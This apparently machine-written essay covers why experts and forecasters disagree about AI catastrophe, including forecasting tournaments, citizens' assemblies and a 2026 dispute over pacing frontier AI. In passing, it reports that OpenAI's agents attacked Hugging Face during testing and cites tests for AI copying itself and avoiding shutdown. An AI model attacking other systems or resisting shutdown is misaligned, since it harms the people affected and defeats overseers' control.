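| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

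The concerned experts' estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still 167 times as high at the end. If the final estimates applied to the fictional release decision, with party A's values, release would be worth about 8.8 on the sceptics' estimate and −192 on the concerned experts'. Eight weeks of discussion would not have changed either group's choice. Many of those who did revise their estimates did not credit the change to the arguments they had heard.

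Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. They also agreed fairly closely about how capable AI would become this century and about the chance of severe harm over a thousand years. They disagreed mainly about when the harm would come and whether society would respond in time. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned experts reasoned from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

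Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a testing organisation, or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. The sceptics put little trust in long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would change their views. New tests may therefore do more than further discussion to narrow disagreement between people who read the same evidence differently.

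This also happens outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had worked with their opponents on joint studies reported whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34 per cent described a change, 24 per cent described none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

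The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Their forecasting records therefore give little reason to prefer either group's estimate for 2100.

### What moved in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeats its questions without asking the two sides to persuade each other. In April and May 2026, it repeated a question from the previous summer about how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Electricity is an 8 on the scale, and the rise of humans is a 10, the maximum. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the average answers of people who took part both times.

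| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew slightly. Most individuals moved little, with 74 per cent ending within one point of their earlier forecast. The panel data cannot establish what caused the change, but nine months of AI news is a more likely cause than argument among the panellists. The figures also do not show that the groups moved closer on how dangerous AI is, since a large impact could be good or bad.

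Agreement among forecasters can also be misleading. In the same survey, all three groups predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. Their median answers were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than seven months of the year remained, so the groups had probably agreed on a figure that was too low.

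The next survey, in May and June, asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 per cent of the world's population dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates for two scenarios. In one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

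| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are not comparable with those from 2023, which concerned a different kind of catastrophe, but they help to explain the range. An expert who says 2 per cent and one who says 10 per cent may agree about how dangerous each world would be and disagree only about which one is coming. They can settle that disagreement by watching what happens. In their written reasons, forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller accidents would lead governments to impose protections before a catastrophe on this scale could happen.

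Both surveys closed before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing in July. Later surveys may show whether such a demonstration changes sceptics' views as much as the sceptics of 2023 expected.

### Finding out what a dispute is about

The dispute over extinction is mostly about what will happen, unlike some other disputes about AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models together to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement, and two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers.

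The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, but both regard extinction as unacceptable and they agree about what AI can do now. Their disagreement is about forecasts and causes, such as how quickly AI will advance and whether people can recover from its failures. By contrast, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute the reductions in loneliness that Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of an AI companion company, reports for her users. He doubts that relief from an artificial partner counts as the good she claims to be measuring.

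Some disputes involve both facts and values. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether displaced workers will recover without government help, and evidence could answer both questions. They also disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average is worth the disruption.

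Koçak and colleagues found that many apparent opponents do not contradict each other. When they paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions, 82 per cent of the pairs on existential risk were incompatible, compared with 37 per cent on jobs and 26 per cent on human relationships. For instance, someone could consistently think that AI companions comfort widowers but make teenagers worse at friendship.

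The study covers one podcast, whose guests mostly make scientific and technical arguments, so it may understate the importance of values elsewhere. Parties A and B would both call extinction "unacceptable", but people who agree on that may still differ about how much benefit they would give up to make it slightly less likely. Speakers in the study left 42.5 per cent of their value judgements unstated, but only about 9 per cent of their factual claims, so an organiser who listens only to what people say aloud could easily miss a dispute about values.

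### Forums for meaning and values

A stakeholder forum brings together representatives of groups with an interest in a decision, such as developers, patients and workers. They agree on what the problem is, set out their interests, and look for options that more of them can accept. Renn and Schweizer (2008), in *Inclusive Risk Governance*, say participants should help to frame the problem, have fair opportunities to speak, and know how their work will reach the people with power to act on it. They also warn that some participants may walk out and others may gain if the talks collapse.

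A citizens' assembly or jury consists of ordinary people with no special interest in the result. The organiser typically draws them by lot, with quotas for characteristics such as age and gender. They hear and question witnesses, discuss the matter in small groups, and write recommendations for the authority that convened them. Renn and Schweizer say that most methods of this type need only 12 to 25 people.

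A jury of 20 may be large enough for a sensible discussion, but it is too small to be sure of representing every view. If 5 per cent of the population holds party C's objection about consent, a randomly chosen jury of that size has about a 36 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it, compared with under 1 per cent for a jury of 100. A small jury is therefore poorly suited to reflecting the public's preferences in proportion. This matters less if the aim is to test arguments, because a witness can present C's objection, which deserves a hearing however few people share it.

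Problem structuring methods are useful when people do not yet know what they disagree about. A facilitator may map each person's goals and beliefs about cause and effect, then revise the map with the group. For example, a hospital's managers and nurses might both ask for a "safe" AI system, and their maps might show that the managers want fewer missed diagnoses while the nurses want enough time to overrule the system. Horlick-Jones and Rosenhead combine such methods with ethnography, the close observation of people in their own setting, which can reveal concerns that nobody raises in a meeting.

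Forums can succeed without changing anyone's values, because participants may think of a better option. Suppose parties A and B still agree that full release carries a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and somebody proposes restricting the model to vetted users. The restriction lowers the chance to 0.05 per cent but reduces the benefit. The table shows two versions of the proposal.

| Option | Benefit if safe | Value to A | Value to B |
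|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | 4.95 | −40.05 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted release, wider version | 6 | 5.50 | 1.00 |
| Restricted release, narrower version | 4 | 3.50 | −1.00 |

Both parties prefer the wider version to the option they originally wanted. Renn and Schweizer call this a true consensus and say it is rare. If only the narrower version is feasible, A would rather have full release and B would rather have delay, but each may accept it as a compromise to avoid the other's first choice. In a "tolerated consensus", people who lose by a decision let it go ahead because they recognize that it serves the common good. If the parties reach none of these outcomes, they may at least agree on why they disagree, and can then present clear alternatives to a parliament or the voters.

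Renn and Schweizer report that their projects often ended in tolerated consensus, particularly in conflicts over where to put unwanted facilities. They also cite evidence that well-run processes build trust, especially locally, where participants know one another. These findings are encouraging for a dispute over a data centre, but less so for a forum on releasing an AI model. Such a release may affect people in every country, and Renn and Schweizer say that trust and consensus are much harder to achieve on highly complex subjects.

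To test a citizens' assembly on AI fairly, researchers would record members' views before and after, ask members which arguments changed their views, and track whether the recommendations became law or company policy. Changes in members' views would not be enough to show that the assembly influenced policy, and a government that adopted its recommendations might have planned to do the same anyway.

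### Asking the wrong people

A forecasting panel has no special authority over values. In the 2026 survey on timelines, 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters expected AI's overall impact on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42 per cent of the public. This gap may reflect different values rather than a misinformed public. About two thirds of both experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, so someone who cares most about relationships could accept all the experts' forecasts and still judge the overall impact negative.

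Forecasters can legitimately predict what other people will tolerate. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That forecast is about what governments will do and gives no reason for or against a restriction. Even this question required the institute to interpret its wording. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but the institute did not count the order because the models had already been released.

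The opposite mistake is to let a public forum vote on a probability, because a majority vote discards any information the minority has. Suppose that 60 members of an assembly of 100 think the fictional model has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and 40 think the chance is 5 per cent. The majority's figure favours release on party A's values. But if each member's estimate is equally credible, the average is 2.3 per cent, at which release is worth about −13.2.

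Real differences can be large. The median member of the public on the institute's panel gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage by 2050, compared with 62 per cent for the median expert and 70 per cent for the median superforecaster. A vote could not establish which estimate was right.

Citizens can also speak about probabilities, and experts about values. A nurse may know that her colleagues ignore a system's warnings on night shifts, which makes an accident more likely, and she should report this as evidence. Renn also includes affected stakeholders when a risk is uncertain, so that they can negotiate between too little precaution and too much. They help decide what to do when the range of probabilities is wide, a decision no forecaster can make for them.

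### Alternating between the two

Critics may object that nobody can divide the work so neatly. For example, the definition of catastrophe in the institute's survey leaves out a world in which everyone survives but loses all political power, so somebody has already judged which losses to ask about. A citizens' assembly has the reverse problem, because the experts who brief it choose which facts its members hear.

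The objection is sound, and separating experts from decision-makers does not remove it. Florin and Bürkler still give a good reason for some separation. In the council's framework, different people are responsible for assessing a risk and for managing it, which is meant to make both tasks more objective and accountable. Both groups work together to frame the problem at the start and to judge the results.

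Paul Stern and Harvey Fineberg proposed a closer combination in 1996, the analytic-deliberative process. Analysts use systematic methods to test claims about the world, and participants discuss what those claims mean and what to do about them. The two activities alternate, so that each can correct the other. For the fictional release decision, the process might go like this:

1. A forum lists the harms that matter to its members, including deaths, disabled hospitals and the loss of political control.
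2. Experts estimate the probability of each harm and explain how they counted borderline cases.
3. The forum works out which probabilities would change its members' choices. For catastrophe, party A's limit is 0.99 per cent and party B's is about 0.1 per cent.
4. Experts look for evidence that would show on which side of those limits the probability lies.
5. If it lies between them, further measurement is unlikely to help, and the forum turns to restricted release, compensation or consent.
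6. An elected body chooses among the remaining options and explains its choice.

Without the third step, the experts might spend months narrowing a range from 2 to 5 per cent down to 3 to 4 per cent, even though this would not change either party's choice. Without the second step, the forum might argue about values even though everyone would choose delay anyway.

The process is slow, and Renn and Schweizer concede that each added viewpoint makes a conclusion harder to reach. A regulator with two weeks before a release may manage only one round. She could still ask the forum for its list of harms before the experts begin, because estimating the wrong harm, however precisely, would waste the little time she has.

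### The dispute over pacing AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was advancing too quickly for researchers to build it safely. He cited the Hugging Face attack and early signs that AI was helping to improve itself. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, independent evaluators would first work inside AI companies, then companies in democratic countries would coordinate their pace, and eventually other countries, including China, would join in.

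The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that frontier AI development needs to slow down. Others objected, for very different kinds of reasons. The table draws partly on The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*.

| Speaker | Claim | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI's abilities are outrunning safety work | Probability |
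| Mark Zuckerberg of Meta | Companies already have strong incentives to make AI safe | Probability |
| Donald Trump | Fears of an AI takeover are a "hoax" | Probability |
| Donald Trump | "Whoever wins AI wins" | Both: what winning would bring, and how much it matters |
| David Krueger, AI researcher | AI could kill everyone, so work on more powerful AI must stop | Both: how likely this is, and what chance is tolerable |
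| Satya Nadella of Microsoft | A handful of companies must not control AI | Mainly values |
| *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper | The plan would shut China out of governing AI | Both: what the plan would do, and whether that is fair |

Zuckerberg supported his claim by noting that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without asking rivals to do the same. One delay is some evidence that incentives work, though the Hugging Face attack is some evidence against this. Evaluators who could compare near misses, postponed releases and ignored warnings at several companies would have much better evidence than either man's example. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, so Amodei's main rival supported this part of the plan.

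The agreement on pace deserves more caution. A company in the lead may favour a slowdown because it expects to stay ahead, and a rival may favour the same slowdown because it expects to catch up. Their unanimity would then be spurious, as it was for the two parties who both wanted mandatory tests.

Amodei's critics also questioned his motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. These interests are a reason to have outsiders check the company's evidence, but they do not change how dangerous the models are. Karpf mainly questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He already agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, so a shared estimate of those risks would not resolve their disagreement.

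If the evaluators found that safety work was keeping up at every company, Amodei would lose his main argument for slowing down. If they found the opposite, Zuckerberg would have to explain why the incentives had failed. In either case, Karpf could object that the companies were still setting the pace, and a legislature would have to answer that objection.
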